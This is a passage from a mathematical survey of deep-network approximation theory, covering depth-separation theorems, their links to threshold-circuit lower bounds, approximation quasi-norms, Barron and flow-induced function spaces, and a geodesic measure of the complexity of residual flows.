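In 20 dimensions, the theorem does not rule out a depth-3 network narrower than the depth-4 one. It first requires the depth-3 network to be wider at $d=31$, and by $d=40$ the depth-3 network must be more than 200 times as wide. If the depth-4 network could move the vertices with fewer neurons, the theorem would require a wider depth-3 network at a smaller $d$.

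### The exponential scale

The moved vertices avoid common hyperplanes only by a tiny margin, and the cubes around them must be smaller than that margin. With the choices made in the proof, the half-width in 40 dimensions must be below $2^{-68{,}000}$. The smallest positive number in standard double precision is about $2^{-1074}$, so it could not represent a cube this small.

Safran stretches the inputs until the target has Lipschitz constant 1, which moves them to a distance of $2^{\Theta((k-1)d^3)}$ from the origin, meaning that the exponent is of order $(k-1)d^3$. The large number can take other forms. Let $R$ be the radius of the region that contains the inputs, $\Lambda$ the Lipschitz constant of the target, and $\varepsilon$ the error that shallow networks cannot beat. Stretching the inputs by a factor $a$ multiplies $R$ by $a$ and divides $\Lambda$ by $a$. Multiplying the target by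 $b$ multiplies both $\Lambda$ and $\varepsilon$ by $b$. Neither changes the size of any network, and neither changes

$$\frac{R\Lambda}{\varepsilon}.$$

If this ratio is exponential, rescaling can move the exponential factor between the radius, the slope and the accuracy, but cannot remove it. The sawtooth has slope $2^k$ on an interval of length 1, so its ratio is also exponential in $k$. For Daniely's target the ratio is only a power of $d$, but the theorem limits the weights. Eldan and Shamir's proof allows unrestricted weights and doesn't need an exponential slope, but its distribution has heavy tails and no finite radius. Cutting off the tails would break the proof, because a network with unrestricted weights can have most of its error in them. Safran's theorem at $k=2$ is the first exponential separation of depth 3 from depth 2 with both a bounded region and unrestricted weights.

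The distribution of the inputs also matters. As Safran reports, Daniel Hsu and colleagues proved in 2021 that when the inputs are uniform on $[-1,1]^d$, a depth-2 network of polynomial width can approximate any target with a bounded Lipschitz constant to any fixed accuracy. A Fourier argument explains why. Expand the target in products of cosines

$$\prod_{i=1}^d\cos\bigl(\tfrac\pi2k_i(x_i+1)\bigr),\qquad k_i=0,1,2,\dots$$

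If the products are normalised, the mean squared slope of the target equals the sum of its squared coefficients, each multiplied by $\tfrac{\pi^2}4|k|^2$. If the slope never exceeds $\Lambda$, dropping the terms with $|k|>\rho$ causes a mean squared error of at most $4\Lambda^2/(\pi^2\rho^2)$. Each remaining term has at most $\rho^2$ nonzero $k_i$, so for fixed $\rho$ the number of terms is polynomial in $d$. Each product is a sum of waves that vary in one direction, which a shallow network can approximate one by one.

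The remaining products are also a fixed basis, so a linear scheme works well here too. In 40 dimensions, the 4.6 million products with $|k|^2\le6$ approximate every target of slope at most 1 with a root-mean-square error below 0.25. But the exponent of $d$ in the number of terms grows quickly as the allowed error shrinks, and by this argument an error of 0.1 takes on the order of $d^{40}$ terms.

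In 2025 Safran, Daniel Reichman and Paul Valiant proved that depth-2 networks can need exponentially more neurons than depth-3 networks to approximate a function on the unit ball, even when its slope and the accuracy are held constant. The proof assumes that the weights are at most exponentially large.

### Why a milder hierarchy is hard to prove

A stronger version of Safran's hierarchy, with a radius and a slope only polynomial in $d$, would for most depths settle old problems about threshold circuits. These are networks whose inputs are bits and whose gates output 1 if a weighted sum of their inputs reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Complexity theorists have studied them for decades, but as of August 2026 they could not prove that depth 3 is exponentially more powerful than depth 2 when the weights are unrestricted, or separate any larger constant depth from depth 3.

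A simple conversion shows how the two subjects are connected. Krishnan and Mossel (2026), in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, point out that for whole numbers $z$,

$$\sigma(z+1)-\sigma(z)$$

is 1 if $z\ge0$ and 0 if $z\le-1$. Two ReLU neurons can therefore replace a threshold gate with whole-number weights, and on bits every threshold gate is equivalent to one with such weights. A threshold circuit of depth $D$ and polynomial size becomes a ReLU network of polynomial width and depth about $2D$. Any proof that ReLU networks of that depth cannot compute some yes-or-no function of bits thus also proves a lower bound for threshold circuits.

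In 2020 Gal Vardi and Ohad Shamir proved a link of this kind for approximating real-valued targets. They assume, among other conditions, that the target is bounded and that almost all inputs lie within polynomial distance of the origin. For $k\ge4$, an exponential separation between ReLU networks of depth $k$ and those of some larger constant depth would then imply that threshold circuits of some constant depth greater than $k-2$ cannot all be converted to depth $k-2$ with only a polynomial increase in size.

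A separation at $k=4$ would resolve the depth-2 problem for threshold circuits, and one at $k=5$ would give the missing lower bound for depth 3. From $k=6$ there is a further obstacle. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich described a broad class of arguments, called natural proofs, that includes the proofs of most known lower bounds for circuits. They showed that these arguments cannot give superpolynomial lower bounds for circuits that can compute pseudorandom functions. Such functions are efficiently computable, but no efficient test can distinguish them from random ones. Threshold circuits of depth 4 can compute functions that cryptographers believe to be pseudorandom.

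Safran's hierarchy avoids the link because none of its inputs lie within polynomial distance of the origin. The other conditions hold, so proving a version with polynomial radius would have major consequences for circuits. Such a proof is likely to be very difficult, though the result may still be true. The exception is a polynomial-radius separation of depth 4 from depth 3, which would have no known consequence of this kind and which Safran suggests trying next.

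### Exact computation

Lower bounds are easier to prove if the shallow network has to match the target exactly. For example, the graph of $\max(0,x,y)$ has three creases, each a half-line from the origin. The crease of a neuron in a depth-2 network is an entire line, and the slope changes by the same amount everywhere along it, so no depth-2 network, however wide, can equal this function near the origin.

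Safran uses this obstruction for a second theorem, which separates depth 4 from depth 3 without an exponential scale. Start with the pyramid

$$t(x)=\sigma\Bigl(1-\sum_{i=1}^d|x_i|\Bigr)$$

and the $2^{d-1}$ points whose last coordinate is zero and whose other coordinates are $\pm1/(d-1)$. They lie on the edge of the pyramid's base. Near each of them, a suitable two-dimensional slice of $t$ becomes $\max(0,x,y)$ after adding neurons and changing variables, so no depth-2 network equals $t$ there. Safran then distorts the pyramid slightly, so that no hyperplane contains more than $d$ of these points while the function keeps its shape around each one.

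If a depth-3 network computes the distorted pyramid, each of the points must lie on the crease of some first-layer neuron. Otherwise the first layer would be affine near one of the points and could be merged with the second layer there, leaving a depth-2 network. Each crease contains at most $d$ of the points, so the first layer needs at least $2^{d-1}/d$ neurons, or 13.7 billion in 40 dimensions. At depth 4, a width of order $d^4$ is enough. On the cube $[-1,1]^d$, the target has values between 0 and 1 and slope at most $2\sqrt d$, so the cube's radius times the slope is at most $2d$.

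Allowing a small error removes this gap. The distortion changes the pyramid by at most $1/(32(d-1))$, and the undistorted pyramid is a depth-3 network with $2d$ neurons in the first hidden layer and one in the second. In 40 dimensions, computing the target exactly at depth 3 takes billions of neurons, but 81 neurons approximate it to within about 0.0008.

Krishnan and Mossel prove a lower bound on exact computation for all depths. Their target function takes $n$ bits $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and multiplies together the square roots of the primes $p_i$ for which $x_i=1$, where $p_i$ is the $i$-th prime. For $n=3$ the eight values are $1,\sqrt2,\sqrt3,\sqrt5,\sqrt6,\sqrt{10},\sqrt{15}$ and $\sqrt{30}$. None of these is a linear combination of the others with rational coefficients, and the same is true of the $2^n$ values for every $n$.

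A network's output is a sum over the paths from input to output. Each path contributes the product of its weights if all its neurons are active and its starting bit is 1, and zero otherwise. Paths can also start at a bias, which counts as a bit that is always 1. So the outputs for different inputs are all sums of terms from the same set of path products, and a network of depth $L$ and width $w\ge n$ has at most on the order of $w^L$ paths. The $2^n$ independent values require at least $2^n$ paths, so $w^L$ must be at least of order $2^n$. Ignoring constants, a network of depth 5 needs a width of about a million for 100 bits. A network of depth $n+1$ and constant width computes the target by multiplying in one factor per layer.

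This is a form of piece counting in which rational independence replaces oscillation. It also depends on infinite precision. Krishnan and Mossel note that threshold circuits of constant depth can compute the first $N$ bits of the product with size polynomial in $n$ and $N$. Their bound gives only a constant width between depths $n$ and $n+1$.

### One hard function and a hard class

None of these theorems directly compares composition with a linear basis. Each gives one hard function for each dimension or depth, and a linear basis can represent any single function exactly by including it, so a class with one member has Kolmogorov width zero for every $n \ge 1$.

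Functions that are hard for shallow networks can be easy for a fixed basis, even when there are very many of them. Eldan and Shamir's targets, before smoothing, take the values $\pm1$ on about $d^2$ thin shells. There are about $2^{d^2}$ sign patterns, but every target is a linear combination of the same $d^2$ functions, one for each shell. A linear scheme with these basis functions therefore needs only about $d^2$ coefficients, while a depth-2 network needs exponentially many neurons for at least one of the targets. The reverse is true of the waves $\cos(2\pi k\cdot x)$, which need few neurons in a shallow network but many coefficients in a fixed basis.

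The lower bounds for depth 2 hold for every choice of inner weights within each theorem's limits, so they also apply to linear schemes whose basis functions are neurons with inner weights fixed in advance. They do not cover bases made of other functions, such as radial ones.

Separating deep networks from all linear bases requires a class of functions that deep networks can represent with few parameters and that contains many nearly orthogonal members. Triangle waves on $[0,1]$ form such a class, since a deep network needs only on the order of $\log\lambda$ parameters to represent one of frequency $\lambda$. The Fourier series of a triangle wave can be used to show that an $n$-dimensional space captures on average at most $1.5\,n/\lambda$ of the squared norm of the $\lambda$ cosine-type triangle waves with frequencies $1,\dots,\lambda$. For $\lambda=2^{20}$, a fixed basis of 100,000 functions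 captures less than 15 per cent on average. Counting pieces shows that shallow networks also fail at the high frequencies. However, best $n$-term approximation needs only one term per wave if its dictionary contains the triangle waves.

Functions like the sawtooth are also rare among those with the same number of oscillations. Telgarsky proved that, for any fixed architecture and any large enough set of points, most ways of labelling the points 0 or 1 make the network misclassify at least a quarter of them, whatever its weights. For the architecture that computes the sawtooth with $k=63$, about 230 million points are enough for this to hold, yet the same architecture can correctly label $2^{63}\approx9\times10^{18}$ points whose labels alternate. Telgarsky left open how to characterise all the functions that shallower networks cannot approximate well, and suggested that an answer could lead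 to algorithms that recover such structure from data.

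## Norms that measure how hard a function is for a deep network

The theorems of Jackson and Bernstein relate how well a linear scheme can approximate a function to the function's derivatives, which one can often work out from the function alone. Since 2019, mathematicians have looked for a quantity that similarly determines how well deep networks can approximate a function. Some define it through the approximation errors and others through the size of the weights, and the two definitions can lead to completely different conclusions about which functions are hard to approximate.

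### The class of functions with a given rate

Gribonval, Kutyniok and colleagues (2019), in *Approximation Spaces of Deep Neural Networks*, start from the errors. Let $\Sigma_n$ contain the functions that networks with at most $n$ nonzero weights can produce, with $\Sigma_0$ containing only the zero function. The depth may be fixed, grow with $n$ or be unlimited. For an exponent $\alpha>0$, put

$$\|f\|_\alpha=\sup_{n\ge1}\,n^\alpha E_{n-1}(f).$$

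This is finite exactly when the error of $f$ falls at least as fast as $n^{-\alpha}$. Finer variants replace the supremum by a weighted sum over $n$.

These functions form a linear space because two networks can run side by side and add their outputs. If one network is shallower, extra neurons carry its output unchanged through the missing layers, at a cost of one weight per layer. A network with $n$ weights never needs more than $n$ layers, so the sum of two functions in $\Sigma_n$ lies in $\Sigma_{3n}$. Hence $E_{3n}(f+g)\le E_n(f)+E_n(g)$, and

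$$\|f+g\|_\alpha\le3^\alpha\bigl(\|f\|_\alpha+\|g\|_\alpha\bigr).$$

A norm would have the factor 1 here, as it does for a linear scheme. With a larger constant the quantity is a quasi-norm, which is still enough for much of the classical theory. (The count assumes neurons that may pass their input on unchanged. Using only ReLU neurons changes the constants but not the class.)

The choice of activation matters more, because some activations let a network of fixed size approximate every function to any accuracy, and then every function belongs to the class for every $\alpha$. Gribonval and colleagues prove that this does not happen for the ReLU and its powers. The class also depends on whether size is measured in neurons or weights. A network with $N$ neurons can have on the order of $N^2$ weights, so a rate of $\alpha$ in neurons guarantees only a rate of $\alpha/2$ in weights, except at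 depth two, where the two rates are the same.

### From smoothness to a rate

The quasi-norm predicts the rate perfectly because it is defined by that rate, so it is useful only if it is finite for functions that we can identify in some other way, such as by their smoothness. Gribonval and colleagues prove this for Besov classes and the activation $\max(0,t)^r$ with $r\ge2$. If the depth is at least $2+2\lceil\log_2d\rceil$, functions with $s$ derivatives in $L_p$ have the rate $s/d$ in $L_p$, for all $s<r+\min(1,1/p)$. For example, in ten dimensions, with $r=2$ and errors in $L^2$, depth 10 is enough for functions with fewer than 2.5 derivatives.

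The proof builds splines with networks. The squared ReLU computes squares exactly, and products can be written in terms of squares, so a tree of $\lceil\log_2d\rceil$ levels can multiply $d$ one-variable splines together. A network of fixed size computes each product, so a sum of $n$ products takes a constant times $n$ weights, which gives the classical rate. For the ordinary ReLU in several variables, the same theorem covers smoothness only up to half a derivative in $L^2$. When depth is unlimited, Siegel's 2024 theorem goes much further and puts functions with $s$ derivatives in the class with $\alpha=2s/d$.

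At a fixed depth $L$, smoothness beyond a certain point stops helping. Take any nonzero function that has three continuous derivatives and vanishes outside a bounded region. For ReLU networks, its rate in the number of weights is at most

$$2\lfloor L/2\rfloor,$$

because the network has at most a constant times $n^{\lfloor L/2\rfloor}$ linear pieces along any line, and $P$ pieces cannot follow a curve more closely than order $P^{-2}$. The exponent $\lfloor L/2\rfloor$ comes from bottlenecks. At depth four, for example, two layers of $N$ neurons with a single neuron between them have about $4N$ weights and can produce on the order of $N^2$ pieces. A smooth bump with derivatives of every order thus has infinite $\|f\|_\alpha$ at depth four as soon as $\alpha>4$.

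### From a rate back to smoothness

The converse direction fails in a more interesting way. If $\varphi$ is itself a network with $n$ weights, its error is zero from $n$ onwards and at most $\|\varphi\|$ before that, so

$$\|\varphi\|_\alpha\le n^\alpha\|\varphi\|.$$

For the sawtooth $h_{20}$, which has 121 parameters and never exceeds 1, this gives $\|h_{20}\|_1\le121$ at unlimited depth, even though the slope of $h_{20}$ is more than a million. The quasi-norm of $h_k$ grows like a power of $k$, while every Besov norm of positive smoothness grows exponentially. Therefore no rate $\alpha$, however fast, guarantees any Besov smoothness when depth is unlimited. The Takagi function, which has no derivative anywhere, belongs to the class for every $\alpha$.

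At a fixed depth, the approximation rate still guarantees some smoothness. A network of depth $L$ can produce a sawtooth with $2^k$ pieces from about $2^{k/\lfloor L/2\rfloor}$ weights, so for $\alpha<2\lfloor L/2\rfloor$ a rate of $\alpha$ can guarantee at most $\alpha/\lfloor L/2\rfloor$ derivatives. For functions of one variable, Gribonval and colleagues prove that it does guarantee this many, provided the derivatives are measured in $L_\sigma$ for a suitably small $\sigma$. At depth 10, a rate of 1 implies one fifth of a derivative, but the theorem in the other direction needs a full derivative to give that rate. If a function has more than one fifth of a derivative but less than a full one, the number of derivatives does not determine whether it achieves a rate of 1.

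There is also no formula for $\|f\|_\alpha$. A particular network gives an upper bound on one of the errors, but a lower bound needs an argument about all networks of a given size, such as counting pieces. Gribonval and colleagues list a finer description of these spaces for the ReLU and its square as an open problem.

### Limiting the size of the weights

Part of the trouble is that weights can be arbitrarily large. The ramp $\sigma(Kx)-\sigma(Kx-1)$ needs the same small number of weights for every $K$, so its quasi-norm stays bounded while its slope grows without limit. Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021), in *Sobolev-type embeddings for neural network approximation spaces*, therefore restrict $\Sigma_n$ to networks whose weights have absolute value at most $c(n)$, for a chosen function $c$.

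The new $\Sigma_n$ is closed neither under addition nor under multiplication by numbers. A somewhat larger network can still absorb a sum, but no fixed factor absorbs every rescaling. At depth two with weights of at most 1, one neuron computes $x$ on $[0,1]$, but $tx$ needs at least $t$ neurons, because each contributes a slope of at most 1. The error for $tx$ stays of order $t$ until $n$ is of order $t$, so the quantity

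$$\Gamma(f)=\max\Bigl\{\|f\|,\ \sup_n n^\alpha E_n(f)\Bigr\}$$

grows like $t^{1+\alpha}$ instead of $t$. Grohs and Voigtlaender repair this with a device from the theory of Orlicz spaces and define

$$\|f\|=\inf\{\theta>0:\ \Gamma(f/\theta)\le1\},$$

the factor by which one has to shrink $f$ to bring $\Gamma$ down to 1. Shrinking is always possible, since it only makes the weights in the last layer smaller. The result is again a quasi-norm, and it is finite for the same functions as $\Gamma$.

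With this change, a rate does imply some smoothness. Suppose the depth is at most $L$ and the weights are at most of order $n^\theta$, and let $\kappa=\theta L+\lfloor L/2\rfloor$. If the uniform error falls like $n^{-\alpha}$, then $f$ is Hölder continuous with every exponent below

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\kappa},$$

and the class contains functions that fail for any larger exponent. With bounded weights and $\alpha=2$, the threshold is $\tfrac12$ at depth 4 and $\tfrac16$ at depth 20. As the depth grows it tends to zero, so bounding the weights does not rescue the converse for very deep networks.

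This has a striking consequence for learning from samples. Suppose an algorithm sees the values of $f$ at $m$ points and has to reconstruct $f$ in the uniform norm, knowing only that its quasi-norm is at most 1. For depths of three or more, Grohs and Voigtlaender show that the best possible worst-case rate is

$$m^{-\frac1d\cdot\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\kappa}},$$

even for randomised algorithms, and that a staircase on a regular grid achieves it. In ten dimensions with $\alpha=\kappa=2$ the rate is $m^{-1/20}$. Ignoring constants, ten weights are enough to approximate such a function to within 0.01, but finding the approximation takes $10^{40}$ samples. A network can produce a narrow spike from few weights, and an algorithm misses the spike unless a sample happens to fall on it. A small quasi-norm thus predicts that a short description exists, and says very little about how much data it takes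 to find one.

### Flow-induced spaces for residual networks

The other approach measures the weights themselves. E, Ma and Wu (2019), in *The Barron Space and the Flow-induced Function Spaces for Neural Network Models*, do this for residual networks of the form

$$z_{l+1}=z_l+\frac1L\,U_l\,\sigma(W_lz_l),\qquad f_L(x)=a\cdot z_L.$$

The starting vector $z_0$ consists of $x$ and some zeros. Its length $D$ and the number $m$ of neurons in each layer stay fixed, and only the number $L$ of layers grows. If the pairs $(U_l,W_l)$ are independent random draws from a distribution $\rho$, then $z_L$ converges to the solution at time 1 of

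$$\dot z=\mathbb E_{(U,W)\sim\rho}\,U\sigma(Wz).$$

E and colleagues call this a compositional law of large numbers. It works like Maurey's sampling argument for shallow networks, except that the averaging is over the network's depth instead of its width.

The flow-induced space contains the functions $f(x)=a\cdot z(x,1)$ that such equations generate, where the distribution $\rho_t$ may now vary with time. To measure them, replace every weight by its absolute value and drop the ReLU:

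$$\dot N=\mathbb E_{\rho_t}\bigl(|U||W|\bigr)\,N,\qquad N(0)=(1,\dots,1).$$

The norm of $f$ is the infimum of $|a|\cdot N(1)$ over all choices of $a$ and $\rho_t$ that produce $f$. This is the $p=1$ case of a family indexed by $p$, in which $p$-th moments replace the mean. For a finite network, the corresponding quantity is the path norm, which multiplies the absolute values of the weights along each path from input to output and adds up the products. One can compute the path norm from the weights by multiplying matrices, but the norm of $f$ is harder to compute because it requires minimizing over all the flows that produce $f$.

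Every function in the shallow variation space belongs to the flow-induced space. The input stays in place, and one further coordinate adds up the neurons one layer at a time. Compositions fit just as well. If $g$ and $h$ have finite variation norms, then the flow-induced norm of $h\circ g$ is at most

$$(\|h\|+1)(\|g\|+1).$$

The direct theorem uses a larger norm, which takes $p=2$ and adds a term for how quickly $\rho_t$ changes with time. If $f$ has finite norm in this sense and $0<\delta<1$, then for large enough $L$ some residual network with $L$ layers satisfies

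$$\|f-f_L\|^2\le\frac{\|f\|_{\rm flow}^2}{L^{1-\delta}}.$$

Since $D$ and $m$ are fixed, the number of parameters is proportional to $L$, and the error falls almost like the inverse square root of the parameter count in any dimension. "Large enough" is a severe condition, though. The theorem requires

$$L\ge C\bigl(m^4D^6\|f\|_{\rm flow}^5(\|f\|_{\rm flow}+D)^2\bigr)^{3/\delta}.$$

For $m=1$, $D=12$, norm 1 and $\delta=\tfrac12$, the right-hand side is about $10^{52}\,C$. Its size may be due more to the proof than to the networks, but it means the theorem describes a limit and gives no usable estimate for a real network.

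In the inverse theorem, residual networks whose weights are at most $c_0$ in size converge to $f$ at every point, at any speed, and the conclusion is that $f$ has a finite flow-induced norm. E and colleagues print the bound

$$\frac{2e^{m(c_0^2+1)}D^2c_0}{m}.$$

A simple example shows that even this exponential is too small. Let every entry of $U_l$, $W_l$ and $a$ equal $c_0$. Each layer then multiplies the sum of the coordinates by $1+Dmc_0^2/L$, and in the limit

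$$f(x)=c_0\,e^{Dmc_0^2}(x_1+\dots+x_d).$$

For $d=10$, $D=12$ and $m=c_0=1$, this function reaches 1.6 million on the unit cube. Its norm is at least as large as its values, but the printed bound is about 2,100, so the exponent must also contain $D$. The theorem also has a version without an exponential, which assumes a bound on the networks' flow-induced norms instead of on their weights.

The direct theorem assumes that the layers change gradually with depth, but the inverse theorem does not guarantee this, so the two are not converses in the way that Jackson's and Bernstein's theorems are. The bound on sample complexity needs another version of the norm, with an extra factor of 2 in the equation for $N$, and the paper leaves open how this version relates to the others. The paper also says that it uses the word "norm" loosely and does not check whether these quantities are norms. With $D$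 fixed, they may not be, because running two flows side by side takes $2D$ coordinates, so the sum of two functions in the class may need a wider flow.

### Unrolling the network into a tree

A year later E and Wojtowytsch (2020), in *On the Banach spaces associated with multi-layer ReLU networks*, built a true norm for networks with $H$ hidden layers. Their construction repeats the definition of the shallow variation space. Let $\mathcal W^0$ be the affine functions, with the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients as norm. Then $\mathcal W^H$ contains the functions

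$$f(x)=\int\sigma(g(x))\,d\mu(g),$$

where $g$ ranges over the functions in $\mathcal W^{H-1}$ of norm at most 1, and the norm of $f$ is the smallest total weight of a signed measure $\mu$ that works. For $H=1$ this is the shallow variation space, apart from normalisation. At every level the construction takes all sums, so the space is linear and the triangle inequality holds with constant 1.

Linearity comes at the price of weight sharing. In a network, many neurons in one layer use the same neuron below, whereas in this construction each has its own copy, so the network becomes a tree. The function and its path norm stay the same, but the number of neurons can grow enormously. This shows up in the direct theorem, which uses layers of width $m,m^2,\dots,m^H$ and gives, for inputs in a ball of radius $R$,

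$$\|f-f_m\|\le\frac{H(2+R)\,\|f\|_{\mathcal W^H}}{\sqrt m}.$$

The network has about $M=m^{2H-1}$ parameters, so its rate is

$$M^{-\frac{1}{2(2H-1)}}.$$

The exponent is $\tfrac12$ for one hidden layer, $\tfrac16$ for two and $\tfrac1{10}$ for three. It does not depend on the dimension, but it shrinks with depth, which E and Wojtowytsch call a "curse of depth". Counting only the weights of the tree improves the exponent to $1/(2H)$. E and Wojtowytsch do not know whether a better construction exists, so the slow rate does not prove that deep networks approximate these functions poorly.

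The inverse theorem is clean. If networks with path norm at most $Q$ converge to $f$, then $f$ belongs to $\mathcal W^H$ with norm at most $Q$, without any exponential constant. An exponential does appear in their bound on how much data learning requires. The bound concerns Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions of norm at most 1 can match random signs at $n$ sample points, and it is

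$$2^H\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2d+2)}{n}}.$$

Each further hidden layer doubles it, so keeping the same guarantee takes four times as many samples.

Even for one hidden layer, classical smoothness gives a necessary condition and a sufficient condition for belonging to such a space, but the two do not match. In the 2026 paper by Li and Wang, more than $1+d/p$ derivatives in $L_p$ for $p<1$ are sufficient for a function to have finite variation norm for ReLU units. A function with finite norm must have two derivatives in $L_p$, but in general has no more. In ten dimensions, this leaves a wide range, from two derivatives to more than eleven, where smoothness alone does not decide whether the norm is finite. Still, the sufficient condition lets us use the theory of differential equations to show that a function belongs to the space, and the deep spaces mostly lack such a method.

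*Deep Networks are Reproducing Kernel Chains* (2025) constructs a linear space for deep networks in another way. A kernel here is a function of an input and a parameter, such as $\sigma(w\cdot x+b)$, and integrating it against measures over the parameters gives the functions in a space. The paper composes the kernels of successive layers, whereas earlier work by Bartolucci and colleagues composed the functions. The space for depth $L$ contains every network of that depth. Conversely, on any $N$ data points, each function in the space agrees with a deep network that has at most $N$ neurons per hidden layer. These networks share all their weights except those of the last layer, so on a fixed data set the space reduces to linear combinations of at most $N$ features. This guarantees that a finite network can fit the data, but the width bound grows with the data set and gives no approximation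 rate.

### Adding up the layers

In 2021, Rahul Parhi and Robert Nowak studied compositions of functions with finite variation norm. For a shallow ReLU network in one variable, this norm essentially measures the total change of slope, $\int|f''|$. In several variables, a similar quantity uses the Radon transform, which integrates a function over hyperplanes. The compositions do not form a linear space, because the sum of two of them is generally not a composition with equally narrow layers. Parhi and Nowak proved that fitting finitely many data points while penalising the sum of the layers' norms always has a solution that is a deep ReLU network of finite width, with skip connections and weight matrices of limited rank. The penalty is closely related to weight decay, a standard training method that keeps the weights small.

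The sawtooth $h_{20}$ shows how far apart the different measures are:

| Measure | Value for $h_{20}$ |
|---|---|
| Approximation quasi-norm, $\alpha=1$, unlimited depth | at most 121 |
| Flow-induced norm | at least 1,048,576 |
| Norm in $\mathcal W^H$, for any $H$ | at least 1,048,576 |
| Total change of slope of the whole function | $2.2\times10^{12}$ |
| Total change of slope, added over the 20 tent maps | 80 |

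The second and third values follow from the slope. Both norms are at least as large as the function's Lipschitz constant, because the product of weights along a path limits how much the path can magnify a difference between two inputs. Every steep function therefore has a large norm, even if a deep network needs few parameters to approximate it. The norms are better suited to predicting how well a network generalises from data than to predicting how many parameters it needs.

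The sum over layers is small because it adds the layers' contributions, while the path norm multiplies them. The sum therefore doesn't usefully limit how much layers magnify one another's errors. With twenty layers as steep as the tent map, keeping the output error to 0.01 can require reducing the error in every layer to about $10^{-8}$. If a shallow network approximates a layer at the rate $n^{-1/2}$, it needs on the order of $10^{16}$ neurons to reach this accuracy.

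## Complexity of a flow as a geodesic distance

In March 2026, Cheng and colleagues proposed a measure of difficulty designed for composition. They treat a deep residual network as a flow and ask how long it must run to turn the identity map into the target. Their main theorem equates this time with the length of a shortest path in a space whose points are maps. For ReLU layers in one dimension, they also derive a formula for this time, which lets us check on examples what it measures.

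### The time a flow needs

A residual layer with step size $\tau$ adds $\tau f(x)$ to its input $x$, for some $f$ in the control family $\mathcal F$. As the number $N$ of layers grows with $T=N\tau$ fixed, the network approaches a flow of duration $T$, and $T$ plays the role of depth. This time is meaningful only if the vector fields in $\mathcal F$ have bounded size and slope, since doubling every field would halve the time needed to produce the same map. Li and colleagues had already limited the weights of their ReLU layers for this reason.

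Let $\mathcal A_{\mathcal F}(T)$ contain the maps that result from running fields in $\mathcal F$ one after another for a total time $T$. The complexity of a map $\psi$ is

$$C_{\mathcal F}(\psi)=\inf\{T>0:\ \psi\text{ is a uniform limit of maps in }\mathcal A_{\mathcal F}(T)\}.$$

A single $T$ has to work for every tolerance, however small. Running a flow for $g$ and then one for $f$ approximates $f\circ g$, so

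$$C_{\mathcal F}(f\circ g)\le C_{\mathcal F}(f)+C_{\mathcal F}(g).$$

This resembles the triangle inequality for norms, with composition in place of addition. It becomes an actual triangle inequality if the flow may start from any map. Cheng and colleagues define $d_{\mathcal F}(\psi_1,\psi_2)$ as the least $T$ for which the maps $\varphi\circ\psi_2$, with $\varphi\in\mathcal A_{\mathcal F}(T)$, come arbitrarily close to $\psi_1$. The complexity of $\psi$ is its distance from the identity. For $d_{\mathcal F}$ to be symmetric, $\mathcal F$ must contain $-f$ whenever it contains $f$, so that every flow can run backwards.

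### Linear combinations in the local norm

A field $v$ that acts for a short time $\tau$ changes $\psi$ by about $\tau\,v\circ\psi$, so moving from $\psi$ to $\psi+\tau u$ requires $v=u\circ\psi^{-1}$. If this $v$ belongs to $\mathcal F$, the move takes time $\tau$.

Fields outside $\mathcal F$ are often available too, because a flow can switch rapidly. Li and colleagues divide a time $t$ into $2N$ equal parts and run two fields $f$ and $g$ alternately. As $N$ grows, the result approaches the flow of the average $(f+g)/2$ over the same time $t$. In the same way, a flow can imitate any weighted average of fields in $\mathcal F$. Let

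$$\mathrm{CH}_s(\mathcal F)=\Bigl\{\sum_i a_if_i:\ f_i\in\mathcal F,\ \sum_i|a_i|\le s\Bigr\}.$$

The local norm $\|u\|_\psi$ is the smallest $s$ for which sums in $\mathrm{CH}_s(\mathcal F)$ come arbitrarily close to $u\circ\psi^{-1}$. If no $s$ is large enough, the norm is infinite.

Linear combination thus returns inside the measure of composition. When the fields in $\mathcal F$ are single neurons, the local norm is the variation norm of the required velocity. The theorem adds up these costs along a path:

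$$d_{\mathcal F}(\psi_1,\psi_2)=\inf_\gamma\int_0^1\|\dot\gamma(t)\|_{\gamma(t)}\,dt,$$

where $\gamma$ runs over paths of maps from $\psi_1$ to $\psi_2$.

The first half of the proof constructs a flow from a path. At each moment the path's velocity is close to a weighted sum of fields in $\mathcal F$, and switching among these fields follows the path in a total time close to its length. The second half starts with flows of duration $T$ that come arbitrarily close to the target. Their fields may switch faster and faster without converging to any member of $\mathcal F$, but a compactness argument shows that their averages over short intervals converge to fields in the closure of $\mathrm{CH}_1(\mathcal F)$. These limiting fields generate a path of length at most $T$ that ends at the target.

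A Finsler manifold is a space with a norm for velocities at each point. The one here is sub-Finsler, because some directions can have infinite norm. For example, if $\mathcal F$ contains only rotations of a sphere about the $x$ and $y$ axes, turning directly about the $z$ axis has infinite local norm. But a quarter turn about $x$, a turn by $\theta$ about $y$ and a quarter turn back about $x$ together produce a turn by $\theta$ about $z$. The distance to that turn is therefore finite, at most $\pi+\theta$ at unit speed.

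The theorem assumes that the domain is compact and that the fields have a common bound on their size and slope. It also assumes that all the flows stay within a smooth space of invertible maps. This last condition holds if the domain is the closure of a bounded open region and every field is zero on the region's boundary.

Several of these ideas are older. Andrei Agrachev and Marco Caponigro studied in 2009 which diffeomorphisms (smooth maps with smooth inverses) a family of vector fields can reach, and Agrachev and Andrey Sarychev later applied similar methods to deep learning. In medical imaging, Faisal Beg, Michael Miller, Alain Trouvé and Laurent Younes published a method in 2005 that aligns two scans by searching for a flow from one to the other with a small value of $\int\|v_t\|^2dt$. That method also finds shortest paths between diffeomorphisms, but the user chooses the norm, usually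 to favour smooth deformations, whereas for Cheng and colleagues the layers of the network determine it.

### An exact formula in one dimension

In one dimension the domain is $[0,1]$, and each layer is a small ReLU network that vanishes at 0 and 1. Each neuron has an inner and an outer weight, and the absolute values of their products sum to at most 1 across the layer's neurons. The flow maps are increasing and keep both endpoints fixed.

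The basic field is a hat with its crease at $c$:

$$c(1-c)-(1-c)\,\sigma(c-x)-c\,\sigma(x-c).$$

The hat's weights add up to 1, which is also the change of slope at the crease. Every admissible velocity is a mixture of such hats, so the local norm at the identity is $\mathrm{TV}(u')$, the total variation (total rise and fall) of the slope of $u$. This calculation does not count the constant $c(1-c)$ toward the norm. The family that Cheng and colleagues print has two neurons and no such constant, so a hat's total weight can be up to 1.5 times as large. Their formula is exact if each layer has an output bias, and otherwise may be too low by a factor of up to 1.5.

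At a general map $\psi$, the chain rule turns the local norm into

$$\|u\|_\psi=\mathrm{TV}\Bigl(\frac{u'}{\psi'}\Bigr).$$

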